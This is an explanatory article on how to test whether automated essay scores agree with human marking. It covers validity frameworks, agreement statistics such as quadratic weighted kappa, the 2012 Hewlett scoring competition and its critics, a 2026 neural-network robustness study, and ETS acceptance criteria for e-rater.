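# Automated writing assessment: how to test whether machine scores track human judgement

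## What an automated writing score claims

Automated writing scoring means using a computer to mark a piece of writing, whatever the technique. The American researcher Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could grade essays, and two years later he published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. The program cost too much to run on 1960s computers to be practical. Commercial scoring began to grow quickly only in the late 1990s, once ordinary desktop computers could run it, and testing companies have since used it on admissions tests, language tests and state school examinations. Today anyone with a marking guide can also ask a general-purpose language model for a grade.

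Automated scoring is attractive because it is fast and cheap, but people disagree about what the scores mean. Suppose a seventeen-year-old writes a thirty-minute essay on whether to close her town's main street to cars, and a computer gives her 4 out of 6. Her school may take that 4 to mean that a trained reader would also have given her a 4, that she would do about as well next week on another topic, that she can write a decent argument in a college course, or that she can skip the remedial writing class. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

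### How people mark writing

Most large examinations mark writing with a rubric, a written description of what a text at each score point looks like. A reader who marks holistically gives one score for overall quality. A reader who marks analytically gives separate scores for qualities such as ideas, organisation and grammar, which the programme then adds up. Many schemes fall between the two. A 1969 scoring guide at the City University of New York listed five criteria at three levels each, short enough for readers to keep in mind while giving a single overall score.

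When a programme adds up separate marks, correct spelling can make up for a weak argument at a fixed rate. A holistic reader also balances the two, but without a written rule for how much each counts.

Readers train before they mark real essays. They study anchor papers, which are sample essays chosen to show what a 2 or a 5 looks like, then mark practice essays and compare their scores with the agreed ones. In many programmes, two readers then mark each essay without seeing the other's score. If the scores are within a point of each other, the programme combines them. If they are further apart, a third, more experienced reader usually resolves the difference. British school examinations mostly rely on a single reader, with a supervisor who re-marks a sample. Some large testing programmes have replaced the second reader with a computer and kept a human as the first.

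An essay's human score depends on how the programme combines its readers' scores. If one reader gives 3 and the other gives 4, a programme that averages records 3.5, and one that takes the higher score records 4. Either could serve as the human reference score, which developers and researchers compare with a machine's score.

### Three kinds of automated scorer

The oldest kind of automated scorer weighs measured features of the text. Developers start with a set of essays that people have already marked. A program measures features of each essay that it can count without understanding the text, such as the number of words, the number of subordinate clauses or the rate of spelling errors. A statistical procedure, in the simplest case linear regression, then finds the weights that bring the weighted total as close as possible to the human marks. To score our student's essay, the program measures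 the same features, applies the weights and converts the total to the six-point scale. Anyone with access to the weights can see what drove the score. However, the features are only stand-ins for the qualities the readers were looking for. Length, for example, helps to predict the mark because good writers often write more in thirty minutes than weak ones.

Neural networks score essays without hand-picked features. The software converts an essay into numbers and passes them through many layers of adjustable weights to produce a predicted score. During training, it compares its predictions with the human marks on all the marked essays and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Many such systems start from a network already trained on large amounts of general text. Neural networks usually come closer to human marks than feature counts do, but nobody can easily say why a particular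 essay got a 4.

Feature-based systems and trained neural networks are both scoring engines, which developers fit to reproduce the scores that human readers gave. If the readers had bad habits, the engine reproduces those too. An engine can also match the readers' scores on the essays it was fitted to and do much worse on new ones, so developers need a held-out sample of scored texts that they use only for testing.

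To use a language model as a scorer, the user gives it the essay and marking instructions that set out the writing task, the rubric and the scale, perhaps with a few marked examples. The model replies with a score and often some comments. Usually nobody has fitted the model to human marks for that examination, so the user has to establish whether its scores agree with those of the examination's readers. The score can change when the user rewords the instructions, and the same essay can get different scores on two runs. Even comments that sound sensible may not describe how the model arrived at the score.

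### Construct, reliability and validity

A test is meant to measure some ability, which testing specialists call the construct. For our student it might be "writing a short argument under time pressure" or, far more ambitiously, "writing". Reliability is how consistent her score would be if the rater, task or day changed. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the score.

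The main American reference on testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by AERA, APA and NCME, the national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement. Under the 2014 edition, testers validate the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, not the test itself, and a score with two intended interpretations needs evidence for each. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016) treated this definition as the field's consensus. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition gave particular attention to five areas, including the expanding role of technology in testing.

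The three associations are now revising that edition. They named a new joint committee in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. NCME also set up a task force on AI in assessment that summer. Until the new edition appears, the 2014 text is the one to use.

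Much of the thinking behind it comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE and TOEFL tests. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he named two threats that he thought were present in every assessment.

Construct under-representation means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability. If the school wants to know whether our student can write, a single timed argument leaves out revision, research and every other kind of writing. The scoring can further narrow what is assessed. An engine that counts errors and clauses may not measure whether her reasons support her conclusion, even if the writing task asked for that.

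Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Messick divided it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. His example of difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers get low scores on material they know. Slow typing could have the same effect in a typed essay test. Irrelevant easiness comes from extraneous clues or familiar material, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. A memorised all-purpose introduction gives a student a small advantage of this kind in an essay test.

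What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admitted that this is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards described. Similarly, spelling is part of what a test of written English measures, but it contaminates the scores of an essay test meant to measure reasoning. We therefore can't judge whether a scoring engine should weigh spelling until we know what the score is meant to measure.

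Messick also said that a simple correlation between test scores and an outside criterion could not establish validity. He wanted convergent evidence, which shows that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence, which shows that they stay distinct from measures of different abilities. Discriminant evidence is important for essay scoring. Evidence that machine scores rise with human scores is convergent, but the machine scores could still mostly track length. Ruling that out takes a separate test, such as comparing essays of equal length or padding an essay with empty sentences to see whether its score goes up.

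Messick went further and counted the social consequences of a test as part of its validity. Some measurement specialists objected that this overloads the concept. But Messick held that a bad consequence does not by itself make a use invalid. It becomes a measurement problem if it comes from one of the two threats. On his view, if an engine rewards padding and schools then teach students to pad, that is evidence against the scores. If an accurate test shows that one school teaches writing badly, the painful result is not evidence against the test.

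### From a performance to a decision

Messick's framework covers many concerns but gives no starting point. Michael Kane, a measurement specialist who also worked at ETS, offered a more practical procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposed that testers write out their claims as an argument, including every inference and assumption needed to get from a candidate's responses to the interpretation and use of the score. They then check that the argument is coherent and complete and that each step is plausible. Shepard credited Kane's approach with making the broad definition of validity workable, since it helps researchers set priorities.

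In its usual form the chain has four links. For the essay about the main street they look like this:

| Link | What the school is claiming | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the performance to a score | 4 is the right mark for this essay under this rubric | Checks on the rubric and the readers; agreement between machine and human marks |
| Generalisation: to other tasks and raters | She would get about a 4 on similar tasks, from other raters, on another day | Several essays by the same students, marked by different raters |
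| Extrapolation: to ability outside the test | She can write a sound argument in a real course | Comparison with coursework or other writing done outside the test |
| Decision: from ability to action | She should skip the remedial class | What happens to students placed above and below the cut-off |

Suppose the school tries its engine on 500 new essays about the main street, and it gives every one the same score as the human readers. That is strong support for the claim that the engine can stand in for those readers on this task. The following week the students summarize a newspaper article, and our student, who argues well but has never learned to condense, gets a 2 from both the engine and the readers. Agreement is still perfect, but her earlier 4 was a poor guide to how she would do on a different kind of task, and agreement on the first set of essays could not have revealed that.

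Agreement with readers whose marks weren't used in training would support only the small part of the second link that concerns raters, not the part that concerns tasks. Messick described why this gap is hard to close. Long performance tasks take so much time that a test can fit only a few, so it gains depth but loses breadth. A computer makes marking cheaper, but the student still spends thirty minutes writing.

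Even the first link needs more than agreement between the engine and the human readers. It assumes that the readers applied the rubric properly and that the rubric describes the right things. If the readers tire and start rewarding neat five-paragraph essays regardless of content, an engine fitted to their marks will agree with them closely, but the 4 will still be the wrong score.

The last link, from interpreting a score to using it, needs its own justification. Kane argued that validating the interpretation of a score does not validate a use that rests on it, and that negative consequences can make a use unacceptable. People can also reject a use without rejecting the interpretation. Our student's 4 might describe her argument writing fairly and still be a bad basis for placement, perhaps because the remedial class turns out to help students who score 4. The same score might work well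 as quick feedback on a draft, where a mistake would do her little harm.

Messick pointed out that arguments of this sort can leave out a step without anyone noticing. He used Kane's own earlier example, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had worked through seven assumptions, but none covered how the total score was built, and that total let strength in some algebra skills hide weakness in others. The same omission is easy to make with essay scores. An essay can get a weighted total of 4 for fluent sentences and correct spelling with hardly any argument, and someone placing students by the total would not see this.

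### Why the human mark is both the standard and a noisy one

Testers compare machine scores with human scores because they have no better standard. Writing is meant for readers, so whether an argument persuades or a story holds together depends on how competent readers judge it. People also decided which qualities the rubric should reward.

People disagree about what makes writing good, though. One group of college composition teachers listed 124 criteria for evaluating it. Rubrics and training are meant to reduce this variety but only partly succeed. Expert readers have given the same score to between 53% and 81% of essays, and have differed by no more than a point on 97% to 100%. Agreement within a point is easy to reach on a scale of four to six points. Some readers also mark more severely than others, and a strong impression of one quality tends to influence the marks for the rest (the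 halo effect).

Critics of holistic marking argue that training raises agreement partly by teaching readers to suppress their natural responses. Two readers may therefore agree more after training, even though both read the piece less like people outside an examination would.

Human error complicates any comparison with a machine, because when the engine gives a 4 and the reader a 3, the reader may be the one who is wrong. Researchers can estimate the random part of human error and correct for it. A second reader also helps, because researchers can then compare the engine's disagreements with those between the two people. Averaging several independent readers is better still, since their chance differences tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove the preferences they share. If every reader marks down an unfamiliar dialect in a test that is supposed to measure reasoning, the average will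 include that penalty, and so will the scores of any engine fitted to it.

Evidence other than essay marks, such as later college grades, could in principle expose such a shared preference. But holistic essay scores have usually correlated only weakly to moderately with later grades, which reflect attendance, subject knowledge and much else besides writing. When an outside criterion is unreliable or contaminated, Messick advised relying more on the other evidence about what the scores mean.

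## The 2012 Hewlett competition and the statistics of agreement

The best-known comparison of machine and human marks dates from 2012, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity that funds education, sponsored a competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). Entrants tried to predict the scores that readers had already given to essays from state school tests. Most states were about to introduce new examinations with a writing section and were looking for a cheaper way to mark it.

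In the essay phase, nine testing companies, including ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, ran their commercial engines in a private demonstration. A separate open contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, drew 201 participants. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner analysed the companies' results and presented them in April 2012. Most of the later argument is about their paper.

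### The essays

The 22,029 essays answered eight writing tasks from six states. In set 1, students wrote an argument for a newspaper about the effects of computers, and in set 2, one about censorship in libraries. In sets 3 to 6, they read a passage and answered a question about it, such as how the setting affects a cyclist or what obstacles kept airships from docking at the Empire State Building. In sets 7 and 8, they wrote stories about patience and laughter respectively. Readers gave each essay in set 2 two marks, one for ideas, organisation and style (2A) and one for grammar, spelling and punctuation (2B), so the comparison covers nine scores.

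The companies trained their engines on 60% of the essays, and the organisers split the rest into two test sets. The published comparison used 4,343 held-out essays, between 304 and 601 per task.

### Measuring agreement

The two simplest measures are exact agreement, the percentage of essays to which the machine and the human gave the same score, and adjacent agreement, the percentage to which they gave scores no more than one point apart.

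Both percentages depend heavily on chance. If nearly every essay gets a 2 or a 3, two people who score at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the exact agreement expected by chance from the exact agreement the two scorers achieved, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. But kappa treats a one-point disagreement as no better than a three-point one.

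Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the relationship between machine and human scores fits a straight line. It equals the covariance of the two sets of scores (how much they vary together around their averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations. A machine that always scores one point below the human score has a perfect correlation of 1.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) starts from the squared gap between the two scores, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss:

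QWK = 1 − (average observed squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

To find the chance figure, imagine shuffling the machine's scores and dealing them out to the essays at random. With h for the human score and m for the machine score, the average squared gap before shuffling is var(h) + var(m) + (mean(h) − mean(m))² − 2·cov(h, m). Shuffling brings the covariance to zero and leaves the other terms alone. Putting both into the formula gives an equivalent one that is easier to calculate:

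QWK = 2·cov(h, m) ÷ [var(h) + var(m) + (mean(h) − mean(m))²]

QWK therefore falls if the machine ranks essays differently from the readers, if its average score differs from theirs, or if its scores are more or less spread out than theirs. QWK equals r when the averages and spreads match, and is closer to zero than r otherwise.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures only the gap between the average machine score and the average human score. It is the machine mean minus the human mean, divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the human scores instead, which gives a slightly different number.

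### Three imaginary machines

Suppose readers score 100 essays on a scale of 1 to 4 and give 10 essays a 1, 40 a 2, 40 a 3 and 10 a 4. The average is 2.5 and the variance 0.65. Three machines score the same essays. Machine A gives every essay a 2. Machine B gives each essay one point less than the readers did, except that a 1 stays a 1. Machine C gives the same score as the readers on every 2 and 3 but turns each 1 into a 2 and each 4 into a 3.

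| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Adjacent agreement | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Pearson's r | undefined | .93 | .87 |
| QWK | 0 | .53 | .78 |
| SMD | −0.88 | −1.22 | 0 |

Machine A has not read a word, yet it reaches 90% adjacent agreement. Its QWK is 0 because its scores never vary, so they can't move together with anything. (For the same reason r has no value.)

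For machine B the average is 1.6, the variance 0.44 and the covariance with the human scores 0.50. QWK is therefore 2 × 0.50 ÷ (0.65 + 0.44 + 0.81), or .53. The 0.81 is the squared gap between the averages, and it is the main reason QWK is low. B's scores are much too low, but they rank the essays almost perfectly. Adding one point to every score raises exact agreement from 10% to 90% and QWK from .53 to .91.

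Machine C's QWK is far better than B's and its average is exactly right, but it never identifies the best or worst essays. A school that uses a score of 1 to find students who need help would find none of the ten. Adding a point or stretching the scale wouldn't fix this, because C gives the weakest essays the same 2 as forty better ones.

No single statistic is enough. Adjacent agreement makes A look good, r doesn't reflect B's severity, and SMD doesn't reflect C's bunching. QWK responds to all these faults but combines them into one number, and most people would pick C over B on that number alone. The simplest safeguard is to print the full cross-table of human scores against machine scores, which shows that C's columns for 1 and 4 are empty.

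### What else changes QWK

QWK also depends on features of the test that have nothing to do with how well anybody marked.

Agreement statistics depend partly on the number of score points. Suppose two readers score 100 essays from 1 to 4, and each gives 10 essays a 1, 40 a 2, 40 a 3 and 10 a 4. They agree exactly on 68 essays and differ by one point on the other 32, including 16 that one reader scores 2 and the other 3. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is .75 and their plain kappa is .52. Merging the same scores into a pass–fail mark, with 1 and 2 as fails and 3 and 4 as passes, leaves the readers disagreeing only on those 16 essays. Exact agreement rises to 84% and plain kappa to .68, while QWK falls to .68.

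QWK also depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose the same two readers move to a school where half the essays deserve a 2 and half a 3, and they again agree exactly on 68 and differ by a point on 32. The chance gap is much smaller because the scores are close together, and QWK drops from .75 to .36. An engine can therefore get a lower QWK in a school with similar students than in a mixed one, even if its errors are the same size.

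The rule for combining two readers' marks into one reference score can change QWK just as much. If the programme at the first school records the higher mark whenever the readers differ, the average reference score is 2.66, though each reader averages 2.5. Each reader then agrees exactly with the reference on 84% of essays, with a QWK of .88. Because the reference is based partly on each reader's own marks, these figures overstate the agreement between independent readers, which is still 68%, with a QWK of .75.

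If the programme adds the two marks instead, the readers' random errors partly cancel. A machine's scores then agree better with the sum than with either reader's marks, even though the machine is no better at marking.

### What the nine companies achieved

This matters for the Hewlett results because the states combined their readers' marks in different ways. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, set out the rules in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, first published in 2013). The task descriptions left out the rule for sets 3 and 4, so he worked it out from the training essays. The table uses his summary of Shermis and Hamner's results. The "median engine" is the middle one of the nine.

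| Set | Task | Reference score | Exact agreement: two readers / median engine | QWK: two readers | QWK: median engine (range of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | Sum of two marks | 64% / 44% | .73 | .78 (.66–.82) |
| 2A | Argument: ideas and style | First reader's mark | 76% / 68% | .80 | .70 (.62–.74) |
| 2B | Argument: language conventions | First reader's mark | 73% / 66% | .76 | .66 (.55–.69) |
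| 3 | Question on a passage | Higher mark | 72% / 69% | .77 | .72 (.65–.75) |
| 4 | Question on a passage | Higher mark | 76% / 65% | .85 | .76 (.67–.81) |
| 5 | Question on a passage | Higher mark | 59% / 68% | .74 | .81 (.64–.82) |
| 6 | Question on a passage | Higher mark | 63% / 64% | .74 | .76 (.65–.81) |
| 7 | Story | Sum of two marks | 28% / 12% | .72 | .77 (.58–.84) |
| 8 | Story | Sum, sometimes with a third reader | 29% / 16% | .61 | .68 (.60–.73) |

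Whether the engines or the human readers do better depends largely on the statistic used. The median engine outperforms the pair of readers on five of the nine scores by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), but on only two by exact agreement.

Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones and performed equally well on source-based and traditional tasks. The claim was stronger in other accounts of the study. While the open contest was still running, *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning*, a post on the education website Getting Smart, quoted Shermis as saying that the engines "did as well or better than the human graders". In a press release, the University of Akron claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

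### Perelman's critique

Perelman objected first to what the study counted as writing. The readers of sets 3 to 6 marked understanding of the passage, and sets 5 and 6 were explicitly labelled as reading tests in their materials. The notes for the airship question listed obstacles a student might mention, such as flammable gases, violent air currents and the cost of reinforcing the frame. Perelman thought even a beginner could write a program that did well on this question by looking for key phrases. A high score from such a program might be correct, but it would not measure how well the student wrote.

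Many of the texts were also very short. The average length in sets 3 to 7 was about 99 to 173 words, and only three of the eight sets averaged more than 360. The organisers had also removed the paragraph breaks, so most of the texts didn't resemble essays in length or layout. Perelman's criticisms on these points are hard to answer. The study can support a claim about marking short answers on reading, but it shouldn't have presented that as evidence about essays.

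Perelman's statistical objection is that the study compared the two human readers with each other but compared each engine with the reference score. He illustrated this with two people applying for a marking job. The employer checks one applicant against an existing reader and the other against the higher of two readers' marks, and tells the second applicant this in advance. The second applicant rounds up whenever he hesitates, and gets the job. In sets 3 to 6, the average reference score was 0.12 to 0.18 points above the readers' own average, similar to the 0.16 in the invented example above, and the engines had learned from reference scores formed the same way.

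For sets 1, 7 and 8, where the states added the two readers' marks, a rough correction is possible. If the readers' marks are equally spread and a machine correlates equally well with each reader, its correlation with their sum is its correlation with one reader multiplied by √(2 ÷ (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the readers. In set 1, r was .73, so the multiplier is 1.08, and the median engine's correlation of .80 with the sum amounts to about .74 with a single reader. In set 7, the engine's .78 becomes .72, the same as the correlation between the readers. In set 8, its .70 becomes .63, against .61 between the readers.

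If that correction is about right, the typical engine ranked the essays in those three sets as well as a second reader would have, and its advantage over people came mostly from summing the readers' scores. That is a respectable result, and better for the engines than Perelman's critique suggests.

Some of the unfairness also favored the human readers. In set 1, each reader chose among six scores, while an engine had to match one of eleven possible totals, from 2 to 12. Comparing the readers' 64% exact agreement with the engine's 44% is therefore no fairer than the comparisons Perelman attacked, although he counted it as a clear human win.

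Set 2 avoids most of these problems. The first reader's mark was the reference, so the second reader and the nine engines all had to match the same independent mark. The second reader beat every engine on exact agreement, kappa and QWK, for both ideas and language conventions. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, and the margin was wide, but it covers only one task from one state.

Perelman suggested that the odd pattern in the QWK results might partly come from the number of score points. He cited 1996 work by Brenner and Kliebsch, which found that QWK tends to rise with the number of points on the scale, most steeply between two and five. That can help explain why QWK differs between sets, but not why engines beat readers in sets 5 and 6, where both used the same five-point scale.

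He also pointed out that the study reported no significance tests. Nine engines, nine scores and five statistics make 405 results, and some of them will look impressive by luck. Luck inflates the top of each range most, because it is the best of nine results. Small differences between engines are also unreliable. With 304 to 601 essays, a correlation near .75 is uncertain by about .04 to .05 either way, so the difference between .76 and .74 in set 6 means very little.

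Perelman counted 28 of the 81 machine QWK values below .70, a common minimum in testing, while only one of the nine human values was below it. He asked Shermis and Hamner to consider retracting the study and to publish the test data.

### The reply and what followed

Shermis answered his critics in a March 2013 interview with Inside Higher Ed. He said that most of their criticisms didn't add up and that they were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had run no regression analysis, and said the companies had let him test their software only on that condition. He added that others could take the work further and that some of the data were already online.

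The condition matters more than the missing regression. Readers of the original paper could not have known about the condition, because the methods section didn't mention it. A company that sells a scoring engine has an interest in a table of similar-looking numbers with no test of whether its own are worse than a rival's or a human rater's.

There is a reasonable case for comparing engines with reference scores, since a state reports the combined score to students and an engine that will replace the whole procedure should reproduce that score. But this can't justify calling an engine as good as a human reader, or better, because it agrees with the combined score at least as closely as two readers agree with each other. A fair test would measure the engine's agreement with each reader separately and compare that with the readers' agreement with each other. Perelman called this the standard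 method.

Shermis later made a narrower claim. An Ohio legislative review by the Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018) quoted him as writing in 2014 that engines could "consistently replicate the resolved scores of human raters", meaning the combined scores. In 2015 he recommended the leading engines, pending more validity studies, as second readers in high-stakes tests and possibly as first readers in low-stakes ones. He also wrote that the technology could not yet tell whether a student had made a good argument, which is most of what sets 1 and 2 asked for.

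The committee also summarised Perelman's later analysis of essay length in the same data. In set 5, word count accounted for as much as 80% of the variation in machine scores, against just over 60% for human scores. This gap doesn't prove that the engines were counting words, because human marks contain random error that length can't predict, and machine marks contain much less. The readers' marks in set 5 correlated at .75. If the 60% describes a single reader's marks, dividing it by .75 to correct for the error gives 80%, the same as the machine figure. If it describes the combined marks, the corrected figure is nearer 70%, and some of the gap remains.

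The committee had its own doubt, which was that a longer answer may simply contain more evidence of understanding.

Randy Bennett, a senior assessment researcher at ETS, disputed the claim that the 2012 study had shown machines to be as reliable as people, even though ETS had itself entered an engine. Smarter Balanced, one of the two groups of states planning the new examinations, expected in 2010 to mark all of its writing by machine, but by March 2013 it planned to have people mark 40% of the writing section. An official told Inside Higher Ed that the technology hadn't moved as fast as the group had expected.

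### The same essays in 2026

The competition's public essays have stayed useful for much longer than its results. Researchers have used them to test whether engines can mark tasks they have never seen, and more recently to test language models. In July 2026, Debelak and Ziegler published *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* in PLOS ONE. They used the essays to try out a wider set of checks, to find out what can be learned about reliability, validity and fairness when the scorer is a neural network that nobody can inspect directly.

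They converted the scores of all 12,976 public essays to numbers between 0 and 1. They then used 60% of the essays to train two versions of DistilBERT, a small neural network that had already learned from general English text. One version predicted the converted score, and the other classified essays as high or low, with the cutoff at .5.

To test the engine's consistency, Debelak and Ziegler split each test essay into a first and a second half and had the engine score the halves separately. The two sets of scores correlated at .66. Because half an essay gives a less reliable score than a whole one, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction that doubles the correlation and divides it by one plus the correlation. The result was .80, which they called satisfactory for some uses. Unlike agreement with a reader, this correlation measures how similarly the engine scores different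 parts of one student's work. But the method assumes that the halves are interchangeable, and a good engine could fairly score them differently because an introduction and a conclusion do different jobs.

As a second check, the authors tested robustness by inserting ten random letters into each essay and scoring it again. The version that predicted a number gave scores that correlated at .98 with the originals, but the version that sorted essays moved 8.9% of the test essays from high to low and only 0.1% from low to high.

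Whether ten typos should matter depends on the essay's length and what the test measures. In a 600-word story they affect fewer than 2% of the words, but in a 100-word answer about airships they can affect one word in ten. That answer came from a reading test whose rubric didn't include spelling, so any penalty there would be construct-irrelevant variance. The study reported the effect for all eight sets together, so the effect on short answers can't be separated from the effect on stories.

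The authors expected fifty random letters to lower scores, and took a clear fall as evidence of validity. Here 22.6% of test essays dropped from high to low, and the correlation for the version that predicts a number was still .93. An engine that reacts to badly damaged text is better than one that doesn't, but a spelling checker would pass the same test. Showing that the engine responds to the quality of an argument would require damaging the argument while leaving the spelling alone.

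Yule's Q, a measure of association for two-by-two tables, repeats the problem with machine B. The authors used it for the high–low version, and it stayed above .99 even after fifty typos. Q is close to 1 whenever one of the two kinds of disagreement is very rare. Almost no essays moved up, so Q stayed high even though more than a fifth moved down. Plain kappa, calculated from the same table, is about .57.

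The organisers had removed all personal information from the essays, so nobody can use them to test whether an engine treats boys and girls, or native speakers and learners, alike. For their fairness check, Debelak and Ziegler compared the eight topics instead, and said this was an illustration of the method, not a real evaluation of fairness.

Even so, agreement varied considerably by topic. The high–low version matched the human classification on 92% of test essays in set 4, but on only 73% in sets 2 and 8. In set 8, the laughter stories, it rated 19.6% of all essays high when readers had rated them low, and 7.4% low when readers had rated them high. It misclassified half of the stories that readers had rated low. The set had only about 150 test essays, so that figure is imprecise, but a school using this engine to find weak story writers would miss many of them.

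The number-predicting version looked better. Its average error on each topic lay between −.01 and .04 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the authors concluded that it had no systematic bias. But like the SMD of machine C, an average error can be near zero even when the machine marks weak essays too high and strong ones too low. The correlation with human scores ranged from .65 on one topic to .85 on another.

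## GRE and TOEFL essays: acceptance criteria and groups of writers

The most widely used rules for deciding how much agreement between machine and human scores is enough come from ETS, which developed them for its own scoring engine, e-rater. ETS has used e-rater on the GRE, which applicants to graduate school take, and on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. According to ETS, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012. Each wrote an issue essay, which argued for a view on a general topic, and an argument essay, which examined the reasoning in a short passage.

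E-rater is a feature-based engine. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes 11 features. Nine cover writing quality, including grammar, spelling, organisation and vocabulary level. The other two compare an essay's words with those in high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same task.

ETS used e-rater differently on the two tests. On the TOEFL, ETS combined e-rater's score with a human rater's. On the GRE, e-rater has served only as a check since 2008, and its score does not count towards the candidate's result. One person marks the essay, and that mark stands if e-rater's rounded score is the same. If not, a second person marks the essay and the two human marks are averaged. A further person reads the essay if the two human marks are more than a point apart.

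### The acceptance criteria

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, argued that agreement with human raters is only part of the case for using a scoring engine. They said testers should also check whether the engine suits the test's purpose, whether its scores relate sensibly to other measures and generalize across tasks, and how the scores affect particular groups of candidates.

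Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, applied these ideas to more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, each with two human marks. Their criteria were:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Fit between what the engine measures and what the rubric describes | None; a matter of judgement |
| Agreement with a human rater | Correlation and QWK of at least .70 |
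| Loss compared with agreement between two humans | No more than .10 on either statistic |
| Gap between average machine and human scores (SMD) | No more than .15 overall |
| The same gap within each group of candidates | No more than .10 |
| Relations with outside measures, such as other test sections or English grades | None; the pattern should resemble that for human scores |
| Effect on the scores candidates would receive | None; a simulation shows how many would change |

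The minimum correlation is .70 because at that level the engine accounts for .49, or about half, of the variance in the human marks. The loss in correlation relative to two human raters is limited to .10 because an engine could reach .70 on a task where two people reach .90. The SMD limit keeps the engine's average close to the human one, and groups have a stricter limit because an overall average can hide errors for particular groups. For example, if an engine scores a tenth of the candidates half a standard deviation too high and everyone else 0.05 standard deviations too low, its overall SMD is almost zero.

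These are sensible reasons for having limits, but they don't justify these particular numbers. Nobody showed that candidates are harmed at an SMD of .16 but not at .14. The thresholds are conventions, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that these thresholds have become widely used.

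The criteria without a number are easier to neglect, as the first one shows. In a chapter of Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, Yigal Attali and two ETS colleagues compared a version of e-rater fitted separately to each writing task with a generic version that used the same weights for every task and left out the two vocabulary features. The generic version agreed with human raters nearly as well. They concluded that the raters had given content little weight. It may also be that counting topic words measures content poorly, so leaving the counts out hardly lowers agreement. Either way, an engine that barely measures what an essay is about can comfortably pass the .70 rule.

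Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS compared GRE essay scores with other measures of writing, using two GRE essays and two pieces of undergraduate coursework from each of about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Trained GRE raters' marks on the coursework correlated at .31 with one rater's essay scores, .38 with two raters', .24 with e-rater's and .33 with one rater's and e-rater's combined. With the professors' original grades, the correlations were .13, .16, .12 and .15, in the same order. The human raters' lead over e-rater shrank, so part of it may have arisen because the same kind of rater marked both the essays and the coursework, though correlations this low are weak evidence. The study also used an early version of e-rater, whose scores bunched around the average. For the TOEFL, Sara Weigle found moderate correlations with outside indicators of writing ability, and few differences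 between e-rater and human raters, in *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks Against Nontest Indicators*.

### How human error caps agreement

Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of test scores, splits a human mark H into a true score T and a random error. T is the average mark an essay would get from a very large number of raters in the same pool. The reliability of a single mark is the share of its variance that comes from T. The correlation between two independent raters' marks estimates this share.

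If a machine's errors are unrelated to the rater's, its score M follows this rule:

correlation(M, H) = correlation(M, T) × √reliability

A perfect scorer gives every essay its true score, T, so its correlation with T is 1. If a single rater's reliability is .70, the perfect scorer's correlation with that rater is only √.70, or .84, because no scorer can predict the rater's own error.

A second rater agrees with the first less closely than the perfect scorer does, because the second rater makes errors too. Each rater correlates with T at .84, so the two correlate with each other at .84 × .84, or .70. A machine whose correlation with T is above .84 therefore agrees with a rater more closely than another rater does. For example, a machine that correlates with T at .90 correlates with a single rater at .90 × .84, or about .75.

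This can happen even though the program doesn't understand the essay. A regression fitted to thousands of marks from many raters averages out their individual errors, and the engine then applies the same weights to every essay. Attali and colleagues' results fit this account. The last two columns below show the formula applied to their correlations for the generic e-rater.

| Task | Two raters | E-rater and one rater | One rater and T (estimated) | E-rater and T (estimated) |
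|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | .79 | .76 | .89 | .86 |
| GRE issue | .74 | .79 | .86 | .92 |
| TOEFL independent essay | .70 | .76 | .84 | .91 |

On two of the three tasks, e-rater's scores were apparently closer to the raters' collective opinion than a single rater's were. That is an achievement, but it is not evidence that e-rater judged writing better than people do, because T includes any preference the raters shared.

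The .70 rule also has the odd effect of requiring a better engine when the human raters are less reliable. To reach a correlation of .70 with a single rater, an engine must account for at least .49 ÷ reliability of the variance in T. That is 61% with a reliability of .80, 75% with .65 and 89% with .55. Below a reliability of .49, even a perfect engine fails.

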